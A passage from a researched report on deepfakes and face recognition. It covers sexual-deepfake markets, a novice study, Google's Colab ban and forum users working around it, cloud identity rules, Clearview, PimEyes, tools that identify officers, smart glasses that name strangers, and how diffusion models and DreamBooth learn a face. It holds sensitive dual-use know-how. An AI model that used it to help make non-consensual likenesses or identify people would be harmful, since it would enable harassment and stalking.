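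Later prices were higher on average. Han and colleagues found 58 posts that mentioned a price. The prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. The highest was for a scene so difficult that a moderator thought only a film-effects professional could make it by hand. Forum moderators warned buyers that anything below $50 would be poor work, but they sold videos themselves and had a reason to discourage cheaper competitors. Most deals were made in private messages, so the public prices may not be typical.

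Rental has become cheaper since Lee's experiment. Rodrigo González and colleagues quote an October 2026 price of $0.33 an hour for a 24-gigabyte consumer card, 60% less than Lee paid per processor-hour. Lee's week of training on four processors took 672 processor-hours, which would cost about $222 at that rate, and less in practice because the newer card is faster. Part of the price difference arises because the T4 is a data-centre processor, and consumer cards usually rent for less. Since 2019, shorter training times have saved more money than lower rental prices, because people can now teach a pretrained image model one person's face in about 15 minutes.

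### What novices could do in two hours

Lee had a technical background and two weeks to work. In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) tested what novices could do in an afternoon. They recruited four groups of students at a university: those who had taken only an introductory computing course, those with several computing courses but no machine learning, those with at least one machine-learning course, and those who had studied visual effects. Only three of the 39 who finished the first session had ever tried to make a deepfake, and those three had used phone apps for jokes.

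The students had to make Kevin, a member of the research team, appear to speak a sentence he had never spoken. They received three hours of video of Kevin facing the camera and a six-second clip of somebody else speaking the sentence. They had two hours to fake both the picture and the voice. They could use any tool they could find, and a researcher would give them guidance if they were stuck for ten minutes. The researchers paid each student $35, plus $10 for a complete fake.

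Mehta and colleagues then invited the same people back for a second session, and 29 of them took part. This time the researchers supplied short tutorials and two published research programs, one that copies a voice and one that moves a person's lips to match a recording. Both programs ran on Google Colab, a website where people can run code on Google's processors, partly for free.

| What participants produced | Any tool (39 people) | Tools supplied (29 people) |
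|---|---|---|
| Fake video and fake voice | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Fake video only | 15.4% | 0% |
| Fake voice only | 10.2% | 31.0% |
| Neither | 51.3% | 10.4% |

The share who made a complete fake more than doubled, but the supplied tools cannot be credited with the whole increase. The students had already practised the task once, and those who came back may have been keener. Even if all ten who stayed away had failed, the success rate would have been 17 out of 39, or 44%, still nearly twice the rate of the first session. Finding the right program was therefore probably a large part of the difficulty. Mehta and colleagues reach the same conclusion and name debugging as the other main obstacle.

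Of the 15 people who produced a fake video in the first session, only one used DeepFaceLab. Five used a research program that animates a still picture, and several others used phone apps. The research program and the apps come with pretrained models that work on new faces, so users don't have to spend days training one. Nobody could have trained a good encoder-decoder swap in the two-hour test, so the study measured the skill needed for quick fakes, not for the elaborate ones that forum members sold.

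The fakes from the first session were poor. A commercial detector that combines four algorithms classified 53.3% of the videos as fake and 26.7% as suspicious, and passed the remaining 20%. The 80% detection rate in Mehta and colleagues' abstract counts the suspicious videos as fake. The video that best evaded detection came from a student who had altered the lips in ordinary video-editing software, a method the detector was not built to recognise. Five human examiners judged that, with the sound on, none of the videos could pass for Kevin speaking the sentence.

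The second session produced better fakes. The detector flagged every video as suspicious, but its algorithms' scores varied widely. One scored the videos between 95 and 99 out of 100 for fakeness, while two others gave them between 17 and 32. With the sound off, the examiners agreed that the videos looked realistic and undistorted. The voice revealed that they were fake because it only vaguely resembled Kevin's, and the examiners could see, when they looked very carefully, that the lips were slightly out of sync. The examiners also knew that they might be watching a fake, so somebody who came across one of these clips on a phone, without a warning and perhaps without sound, would be easier to fool.

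The results suggest only that, around the start of the 2020s, students with some computing knowledge could often make a deepfake in two hours if somebody told them which program to use, but not one that would survive close inspection. They also had ideal footage of Kevin, whereas a real target might have left only a few blurred clips.

WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, made a talking video of himself from one photograph and 60 seconds of audio and posted it on LinkedIn. The movements were stiff, but people who did not know Mollick well might not have noticed. *Deepfake Technology Unveiled* (2025) describes how cheap, easy tools can produce realistic fakes with few resources. Some programs now swap faces live during a video call. On the forum that Han and colleagues studied, 17 of the 141 code projects that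 members linked to worked with very little data, in some cases a single picture. A buyer who described the target as their partner reported receiving a video within a week after sending a few photographs.

### Google closes a free source of processors

Between 2018 and 2022 cloud companies had little objection to face swaps, and some used them as advertising. Paperspace, a cloud provider, acknowledged harmful uses in its blog post *DeepFake Faceoff w/ Dr. Fakenstein & CtrlShiftFace* but celebrated two customers well known for their comic face swaps. Oracle's demonstration was the same kind of marketing.

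Google was the most popular provider on the sexual deepfake forum because its Colab service lent people a processor for free. Han and colleagues counted 92 links to Colab, against 26 to Paperspace and 10 to Amazon's cloud. In 2019 one member reported that work that took a day on their own computer took an hour on Colab. Colab also let people with an old laptop and no money make deepfakes they otherwise couldn't have made.

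In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab. Many forum members learned of it when their work stopped. Over the following month they reported repeated disconnections, asked each other for help and guessed at how the ban worked. They concluded that Google was looking for DeepFaceLab's code. One member, who knew of no other free option, hoped the block would be temporary.

Google probably banned deepfakes from Colab both to prevent abuse and to save money. The timing fits the first motive, since sexual deepfakes had been spreading quickly since 2021. But Colab's list of forbidden uses put deepfakes next to cryptocurrency mining and password cracking, which suggests that cost mattered too. Face-swap training occupies a processor for days, and Google was paying for it. The ban also made no distinction between sexual fakes and parodies, as one would expect if Google wanted to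 limit heavy processor use as well as abuse.

People who lost access could buy a graphics card, pay another cloud provider or try to get around the ban. Some soon got around it, because Google's check detected a particular program and not what the program was making. Google and the forum's members then kept reacting to each other's changes. In July 2024, some members reported that Colab worked for them, and others reported errors.

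The alternatives were worse for beginners because they charged money or were less familiar, and the forum had fewer guides for them. When one member asked how a rival service compared with Colab, a moderator admitted never having used it and suggested looking for video tutorials. Han and colleagues conclude that changes like the Colab ban make deepfakes significantly harder to make without ending the abuse, and that this may be enough to turn away people with less money or skill. They describe the evidence as anecdotal. It consists of complaints by people who stayed on the forum, so it cannot show how many gave up and left. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer videos appeared after May 2022.

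### What a cloud provider can see

Google could recognise DeepFaceLab because Colab users write or paste their code into Google's own website, and Google manages the software that runs it. Ordinary rented compute is more private, because the customer gets a bare machine, installs whatever they like and controls what happens on it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sorts information about a customer by how easily a provider can get it. To bill customers, providers must already know who pays, which processors they rent and for how long. They collect more data to keep their machines working, and could gather some further data with existing tools. They typically cannot inspect or keep other information, because they designed their services that way. Customers can also falsify much of what they tell a provider about themselves.

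The hardest thing for a provider to check is what a customer does with the rented processors. A provider can ask what the customer intends to do, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that the answer is hard to verify. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Businesses and hospitals have good reasons to want this privacy, and a provider that searched every machine for suspicious pictures would lose them as customers.

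A face swap looks like one or more graphics processors under heavy load for hours or days to a provider that sees only the bill and the load. A student training a network to recognise birds would produce the same pattern. The provider can easily tell large jobs from small ones, because customers have to order the processors, but a job's size does not help identify a deepfake. The provider's best opportunity to act comes when somebody complains. It can close the account that made a video if it knows which account that was, but the victim usually sees only the video and cannot tell where it was made.

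### Identity checks and small jobs

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed on January 29, 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Banks have had similar "know your customer" duties for years. The proposal also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It targeted foreign hackers and foreign developers of powerful AI, not deepfakes.

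The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders on which the department had relied.

Even if the department had adopted the proposal, its two main duties would have affected deepfakes very differently. One would have made providers report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. The revoked order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for such models. Lee's four processors, running for a week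 at their full rated speed for this kind of work, could have done about

4 × 65 trillion per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations

The threshold is more than 600,000 times higher. A face swap that costs a few dollars is even further below it, and a network that draws one person's face is useless for breaking into computers. Any plausible threshold that extended this duty to deepfakes would also make providers report nearly every student project.

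The duty to check identities had no such minimum. It would have applied to any foreign person who opened or kept an account, so somebody in France who rented one processor from an American provider for an hour would have had to identify themselves. The rule would not have covered Americans, or anyone who rented from a provider with no American connection.

An identity check also would not show the provider what the customer is making, but it could discourage people who depend on being anonymous and help the police once they had traced a video to a provider. The forum's members complained about cloud companies that refused cryptocurrency or scanned files on their servers, which suggests that some of them did not want a provider to know who they were, so a check might have discouraged them. But every harmless customer would have to hand over the same documents, and someone determined to avoid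 the check could use somebody else's.

US rules adopted since then deal with much larger amounts of computing. In January 2026 the government made some licences to export chips to China conditional on the recipient checking its customers' identities, to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to a rule in the Federal Register. A rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, American export controls had generally not treated renting out computing power as an export. The government set out that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

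The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits handled in each operation. Lee's four processors together score about 4,200 by that measure, so a customer would need almost 3,000 four-processor machines to reach the threshold. The rule also covers only computing power provided to companies from those places, so it does not cover everyone who could make a deepfake.

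None of these measures applies to people who work on their own computers. Petrov and colleagues needed only a gaming graphics card for their three-hour swaps, and someone who buys one has no cloud provider that could identify them or close their account.

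## 2019 to 2026: attempts to restrict face recognition, and what people built anyway

Between 2019 and 2026, researchers, cloud companies, courts and regulators tried to restrict the training photographs, commercial services and galleries used for face recognition. They had some success controlling who could buy the most powerful services, but free models stayed available and the largest galleries kept growing. Individuals also built their own systems, several of them to identify the police.

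### Withdrawn photographs and surviving models

MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset Microsoft published in 2016, contained about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, taken from the web without their permission. DukeMTMC was a dataset of video of people on Duke University's campus. Both disappeared from their creators' websites in the spring of 2019, after Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated how researchers had made such datasets and who was using them. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had retired its site "because the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020).

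In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) checked whether the withdrawals had worked. They looked for surviving copies and read roughly a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it.

| What remained after the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Available from two public archives | No copy found |
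| Derived datasets that still contained the images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub pages offering models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in the sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times in 2020. An earlier post by the same three researchers, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used the Duke footage after its withdrawal, many of them at leading conferences.

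Most of this use was through derived versions of MS-Celeb-1M. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up copy, with the faces already aligned, as training data for a 2019 workshop. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* examines what happens to people whose pictures end up in such collections, and its experiments used the Imperial copy to make the test realistic. Microsoft's explanation gave nobody a reason to stop using the data, and Peng and colleagues think that clearer statements from the creators might have helped.

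Licences had little effect either. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 GitHub pages that Peng and colleagues originally found offered their models under licences that permitted commercial use. In online discussions, programmers said that nearly everyone assumed a dataset's licence did not cover models trained on it. One said that "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, asked about similar models, could not give an official answer.

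*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. An earlier search had found 21, but the two teams searched in different ways, so the number may not have fallen. Either way, models already trained on the photographs kept working without them.

### Cloud companies turn away the police

In June 2020, amid protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three large American companies limited their face recognition services within days of each other. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred the police from using Rekognition for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law to regulate it.

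The refusals by Amazon and Microsoft applied only to the police. The day after Amazon's announcement, a newspaper or a stalker with a credit card could still have used Rekognition to repeat the Bryant Park experiment. In 2022 Microsoft went further and began requiring customers to apply for access to the functions that identify people, but this did not affect anyone using dlib or ArcFace on their own computer.

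The police also had other suppliers. By June 2020, one small company was offering them a far larger gallery of faces than Amazon ever had. Nobody seems to have measured whether American police ran fewer face searches after that month.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had copied billions of photographs from public websites and social networks. Its customers upload a picture of an unknown person and get back other pictures of that person, each with a link to its source page. The reporter Kashmir Hill learned of the company from police records in 2019 and described it in the New York Times in January 2020.

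Clearview's technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook quizzes, phone games and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photographs. In a talk at UVA Law, Hill said that the step from there to Clearview "speaks to the power of open-source technology". On Hill's account, Clearview's technology was no better than Google's or Facebook's, but it was willing to release the kind of tool that both had judged too dangerous.

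Clearview first offered the app to hotels, property companies and billionaires. It turned to the police after a security executive who had worked for the New York Police Department saw the app and made introductions. Hill told Justin Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that officers could start a free trial with little more than an email address, and used the results in real cases years before the company submitted its algorithm for government testing. BuzzFeed News reported in January 2020 that Clearview had promoted itself with a case, though the New York police said the company had played no part in it.

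Clearview ran the searches on its own computers, so it could see them all. While Hill was reporting on the company, it set an alert for her face. When police officers ran her photograph as a demonstration, Clearview phoned them and told them not to talk to her. The operator of a hosted service can also use this kind of oversight to stop abuse.

The restriction with the clearest effect has been a 2008 Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get people's consent before using their faceprints. According to EFF, it has effectively curbed face recognition in the state. The ACLU sued Clearview under this law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law, and it required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview's only customers now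 are federal and state agencies and their contractors, according to the appeals court judge Hamilton (2026) in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

That opinion concerned separate lawsuits, in which people whose faces were in the database sought money. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 the two sides agreed that if the company was sold or went public, the people in the database would share a payment worth 23% of the company's value. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* cites an estimate of $51.75 million for this stake, which implies that the company was worth about $225 million.

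A district judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the appeals court set it aside on July 13, 2026. An Illinois resident would have received ten times the share of a person from most other states, and nobody had represented the people with the smaller share in the negotiations. The court did not object in principle to paying people in equity, or to a settlement that put no new limits on Clearview's business. It accepted that the company was unlikely to give up its business model and that a trial might have used up its money. By the time of the ruling, six and a half years after Hill's article, the people in the database had received nothing from this case.

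European regulators drove Clearview out of their markets, but the company kept their citizens' face data. The UK fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million that year, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Hill told Hendrix in September 2023 that Clearview had stopped doing business in Europe and had so far paid none of the fines. In *60 miliard tváří* (2026), Vlačihová described the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its privacy law, and judged that the test was going badly. Regulators can threaten a company's local customers, but they have much more difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no office, staff or bank account in their country.

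In the British case, the courts are still deciding whether UK privacy law covers Clearview. The law applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A tribunal found in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal partly reversed this in October 2025. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and argues that, if its customers do, they are foreign governments outside the law's scope. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, replies that a government's exemption does not pass to a private contractor. Rijo had to take Clearview's arguments from the charity's filing, so they may be stronger than they appear in the article.

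Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The difficulty may be partly practical, since a photograph copied from the web often doesn't show which country the person lives in.

The gallery kept growing despite these actions. It held about 3 billion photographs when Hill discovered it and 30 billion when she spoke to Hendrix. National Law Review put it at more than 60 billion in its account of the 2025 settlement.

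### A face search that anyone can buy

The settlement with the ACLU closed Clearview to the public, but anyone could already use PimEyes, a website that searches the web for a face. Users upload a photograph and see similar faces, and subscribers also get links to the pages where the pictures appear. When Hill first tried it, the results were poor and came disproportionately from pornographic sites. Later she tested it on colleagues at the New York Times, with their consent, and it found one who was wearing a face mask and another in glasses and a hat. These were a few hand-picked searches, so they don't show how often the site is right.

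The site asks users to search only for their own face, but Hill found no technical measure to enforce this, and the daily allowance of dozens of searches is probably far more than anyone would need for that purpose. Köver reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (2026) that by October 2026 a German subscriber paid €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, which is about one and a half cents per search if the full allowance is used. FindFace charged about twice that in 2016 and covered only one social network.

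The European Union's AI Act prohibits products of this kind, AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but each country had to appoint an authority to enforce it, and Germany did so only in the summer of 2026. Köver reports that that authority, the Federal Network Agency, had received one complaint about PimEyes by October. The agency could open an investigation without a complaint, but would not say whether it had opened one. PimEyes was still selling subscriptions to Germans.

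PimEyes would be hard to restrict. Hill described it as having headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, legal services in the Caribbean and an owner in the country of Georgia. It lets people remove themselves from its results, which Hill interpreted as an attempt to avoid being shut down.

### Identifying police officers and rioters

During the protests of 2020, some police officers in Portland, Oregon, covered their name badges. In response, Christopher Howell, an activist and self-taught programmer, worked on a system to identify them. Hill reported in the New York Times that October that Howell had used ready-made image recognition tools and collected thousands of pictures of officers from news articles and social media. As with FindFace, assembling the collection of photos was the hard part. The system could recognise about a fifth of the force. Portland had just passed one of the country's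 strictest face recognition laws, which covered the city and private businesses but not individuals like Howell.

In January 2021 a site called Faces of the Riot published more than 6,000 faces from the attack on the US Capitol. Its makers had run open-source software on 827 videos posted to the social network Parler. To remove duplicates, the software had to work out which pictures showed the same person. The site displayed no names, so its makers were right to say that it detected faces and did not identify them, but it did most of what a recognition system does. It lacked only a gallery, the set of known faces that a system searches for a match, and any visitor could have supplied one by uploading a face to PimEyes. The pictures also included people who had stood outside the building and broken no law.

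The artist Kyle McDonald's 2025 site, which included officers' names, let visitors compare a photograph of a Los Angeles police officer with more than 9,000 official headshots from public records. The comparison ran in the visitor's browser, which is practical because faces stored as embeddings take up little space. At 128 numbers per face, as in FaceNet, 9,000 officers would fit in about 4.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one or two phone photographs. The visitor's photograph stayed on their device, and no cloud provider processed the searches, so none could refuse them. A web host could still take down the site, but not copies that people had saved.

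People who build these tools argue that identifying officers makes the police accountable, because an officer on duty exercises public power and someone beaten by an officer needs to know whom to name in a complaint. The police already use face recognition on protesters, and defenders of the tools see no reason why only one side should have it. Some evidence suggests that amateurs can use face searches responsibly. After the Capitol attack, volunteers called Sedition Hunters used public face search sites to identify some of the participants and passed the names to the FBI.

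Opponents reply that a name soon leads to a home address, and that whoever builds the tool cannot choose who uses it. Los Angeles had released officers' headshots to a journalist, then sued in 2023 to get them back because they included people in undercover roles. It dropped the case the following year. Some officers sued a website's owner over posts they read as offering a bounty on the people in the photographs. That happened two years before McDonald's site appeared, so face recognition did not cause it, but a tool that turns a face into a name would make such threats easier to carry out. The tool could also name the wrong person. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a photograph of somebody who is not in the Los Angeles gallery would match one of the 9,000 officers about 9% of the time. Amateurs also make this mistake without software. After the Capitol attack, they wrongly accused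 a retired Chicago firefighter, apparently because they had noticed a resemblance by eye.

Much of this disagreement depends on whose faces the tool searches and what it displays. A search limited to on-duty public employees, which returns a name and serial number for a complaint, exposes far fewer people than PimEyes does. Such a search would be less necessary if officers wore numbers that anybody could read. Faces of the Riot is harder to defend on these grounds because it displayed thousands of private citizens without separating crime suspects from people who were only nearby. Nobody seems to have counted the complaints that such tools made possible or the people harassed with their help.

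### Glasses that put a name to a stranger

In the autumn of 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses to PimEyes so that the wearer could search for a face without stopping to upload a photograph. Their software picked out faces in video from the glasses' camera and searched for them. A language model then worked out the person's name from the web pages PimEyes found, and people-search sites supplied details such as a home address. The results appeared on a phone. Nguyen and Ardayfio tried it on classmates and on strangers, some of whom believed they had met the students before.

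The students combined services that anybody could already buy, rather than building a new recognition network or gallery, and declined to release the code that connected them. They said they wanted to warn people, and published instructions for getting removed from the databases they had used. As Meta pointed out, the same search would work with a photograph from any camera, but glasses make it much easier to photograph people without their noticing. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but some owners have physically disabled it, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026).

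Companies have been working on similar products. Hill has tried augmented-reality glasses that run Clearview's app. The wearer looks at somebody, taps a button and sees who they are. In June 2026 WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the phone app that accompanies Meta's glasses. Horne reports that the feature appeared designed to identify people in view of the camera and did not appear to be switched on, and that Meta had added its core components as early as January. Meta said it was only exploring the technology.

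*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) also describes the removal. This suggests that publicity can still delay a large company with a reputation to protect, though it does not mean that Meta has abandoned the idea. PimEyes, by contrast, is still selling searches despite bad publicity since 2020.

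Unlike the Harvard students, Meta also would not need a scraped gallery like the one PimEyes uses, because it owns Facebook and Instagram, where people have spent two decades putting names to faces.

### Evidence of harm by private users

Cases of private users causing harm with face recognition are well documented, but there are hardly any counts of them. The Dvach campaigns against women in the sex industry remain the clearest example of organised harassment. One heavy user of PimEyes told Hill about using it to find the real names of pornographic performers. The user later went through a list of Facebook friends, searching only for the women, to see whether there were naked pictures of them online. The user claimed to do nothing with the results. Even if that was true, the women had no way to know that somebody had searched for them.

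Face recognition by businesses is better documented than its use by individuals. The owner of Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, uses it to turn away lawyers whose firms are suing the company. The company built its gallery from portraits on the firms' websites, the same kind of source the Bryant Park journalists used. When Hill went to a hockey game there with one such lawyer, a guard stopped them by the time they had picked up their bags from security. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The commission alleged that the company's system had produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers. This is probably the largest documented set of errors by a private user, and it came to light because a regulator could demand the company's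 records.

Police errors are easier to count because an arrest leaves a court record and gives the person a reason to ask how it happened. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, which is certainly a minimum. A woman whose stalker found her through a face search may not know about the search, and no one can trace the harm to a search engine unless the stalker confesses or the police seize a computer. The operators could publish how many different faces each subscriber searches for, which would at least show how many people ignore the rule about searching only for themselves, but they have little reason to.

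The single German complaint about PimEyes is therefore weak evidence that the site does little harm. Köver quotes the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warning that PimEyes makes stalking and intimidation possible. This is a reasonable inference from how the site works and from the cases above, but the site's critics don't have numbers on how often these things happen either.

Companies that collect images of faces can also leave them exposed. Arntz (2026) reports in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that in August 2026 a researcher found nine million images belonging to a people-finder service in a database that anyone could open.

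### Altering photographs to defeat recognition

People who do not trust companies or regulators to protect them can try altering their own pictures. In 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that slightly alters photographs before their owner posts them. The changes are hard to see, but they move a photograph's embedding away from those of unaltered pictures of the same person. If all of a person's photographs in a gallery are altered this way, a new, unaltered picture of that person should no longer match them. In the researchers' own tests, Fawkes worked very well, including against commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon.

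Later tests showed that altering photos gave much less protection against face recognition than earlier tests had suggested. In 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that developers could train recognition systems to ignore the changes by using altered photos as training data. This was easy because the programs that made the changes were public. Newer networks also resisted some of the changes without any special training.

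A company that has copied an altered photograph can run it through every better network that appears, and the person in it cannot go back and improve the alteration. An alteration that works today would therefore have to defeat the software of the next decade as well. It also does nothing about unaltered pictures already online, or those that friends, employers and strangers post.

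## 2022 to 2024: downloadable image models that can be taught a person's face

The face-swapping programs of 2017 to 2022 needed thousands of pictures and days of processing because each network learned two faces and almost nothing else. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, had already learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures what people, clothes, rooms and lighting look like. It ran on a gaming graphics card, and people soon found ways to teach it a specific person's face from a small set of photographs. By the end of 2024, one website offered more than 34,000 models for generating pictures of particular real people.

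### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which means that a user types a description, called a prompt, and the model draws it. It belongs to a family called diffusion models, which learn to draw by cleaning up damaged pictures. During training, the software takes a picture and mixes in random noise, like the static on an untuned television. Sometimes it adds only a trace, and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains visible. The network then has to predict the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

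loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε is the noise that the software added, x_t is the noisy picture, t is the noise level and ε_θ is the network. The software added the noise itself, so it can always check the prediction against the right answer.

To predict the noise well, a network must have learned what pictures look like without it. For example, if one eye is faintly visible through the noise, a good prediction depends on where the other eye usually is.

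To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the software removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat. Rombach and colleagues mention models that needed between 25 and 1,000 rounds. The early rounds set the rough layout, and the late ones add detail. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes, so a user can make as many versions as they like.

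The prompt steers this process through a second network, the text encoder, which turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. The drawing network combines these with the picture by a calculation called cross-attention:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) · V

Q holds one list of numbers for each region of the noisy picture, and K and V each hold one list for each word. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for how relevant each word is to each region. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and softmax converts them into shares that add up to one. Each region then receives a blend of the words' V lists, weighted by those shares. If the prompt is "a dog in a red hat", the region where the hat is forming can draw mostly on "red" and "hat".

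CompVis, a research group in Munich, and the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion with computing power from Stability AI. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers dropped the caption 10% of the time in the later stages of training, so the network learned to predict noise both with and without a prompt. When generating an image, the software can compare the two predictions and exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

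Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues report that training the most powerful earlier diffusion models would take a single graphics processor 150 to 1,000 days, and that much of that computation went into detail too fine to see. They therefore first trained an encoder and a decoder similar to those in a face-swapping program, but able to compress and restore pictures of anything. Their method then adds and removes noise only in the compressed version, and the decoder converts the result into pixels once, at the end.

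In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. Its compressed version has four values at each of 64 by 64 positions, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. This reduction is the main reason a home graphics card could run the model, but it also loses some detail. A face 64 pixels wide spans only eight positions in the compressed picture, which may be one reason for the model card's warning that faces might not come out properly.

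Training remained expensive even so. CompVis reports 150,000 hours on A100s, a type of data-centre processor.

### August 2022: "they released the whole thing"

Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*. The article also quotes a warning from TechCrunch that fake images of public figures would open "a large can of worms", even if they were not yet fully convincing. Meanwhile, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

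Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on August 22, 2022. Anyone could download the weights and code, and the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080* had already reported that a gaming card with 10 gigabytes would be enough. Six days after the release, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the one crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing."

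Ordinary users now paid only for electricity to make pictures. The licence allowed commercial use and made ethical and legal use the user's responsibility. The model card listed impersonating people without their consent as misuse. Nobody could enforce the licence or the card's rules on a private computer. Stability AI also included a classifier to remove unwanted pictures, but users could adjust it because it ran on their own machines.

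Owning the weights also let people change them, which DALL-E's customers could not do. Volunteers wrote programs for using the model through buttons and menus. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), these programs let people without advanced technical skills personalise a model. Many personalised models copy a drawing style or a cartoon character. *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024) describes adapting diffusion models to depict Gaúcho heritage, the culture of South America's cattle-herding plains.

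### Teaching the model one subject

As released, Stable Diffusion could draw a woman at a desk, or a rough likeness of someone famous enough to appear often in its training pictures. It could not draw a likeness of the user's neighbour, even from a very detailed prompt, because thousands of different faces would fit the description.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) solved this problem in *DreamBooth* by adding a word to the model's vocabulary. They took three to five photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog, captioned each one "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare word with almost no learned meaning, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. The prompt "a [V] dog in the Acropolis" then produced images of that dog in a place where it had never been photographed.

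The ordinary noun in the caption, such as "dog", matters because it connects the new subject to what the model has already learned about dogs. Ruiz and colleagues tested five subjects and scored how closely the generated pictures resembled the real subject. The score was 0.74 with the right noun, 0.45 with a wrong one and 0.30 with none. Calling a backpack a "can" sometimes produced a cylindrical backpack.

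Fine-tuning on so few pictures can also damage the model. It may start to give every dog the new dog's face, or copy the poses in the photographs. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues had the original model draw many ordinary dogs and mixed those pictures into the training:

loss = error on the subject's photographs + λ × error on the model's own pictures of dogs

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The fine-tuned model then has to keep drawing other dogs as it did before.

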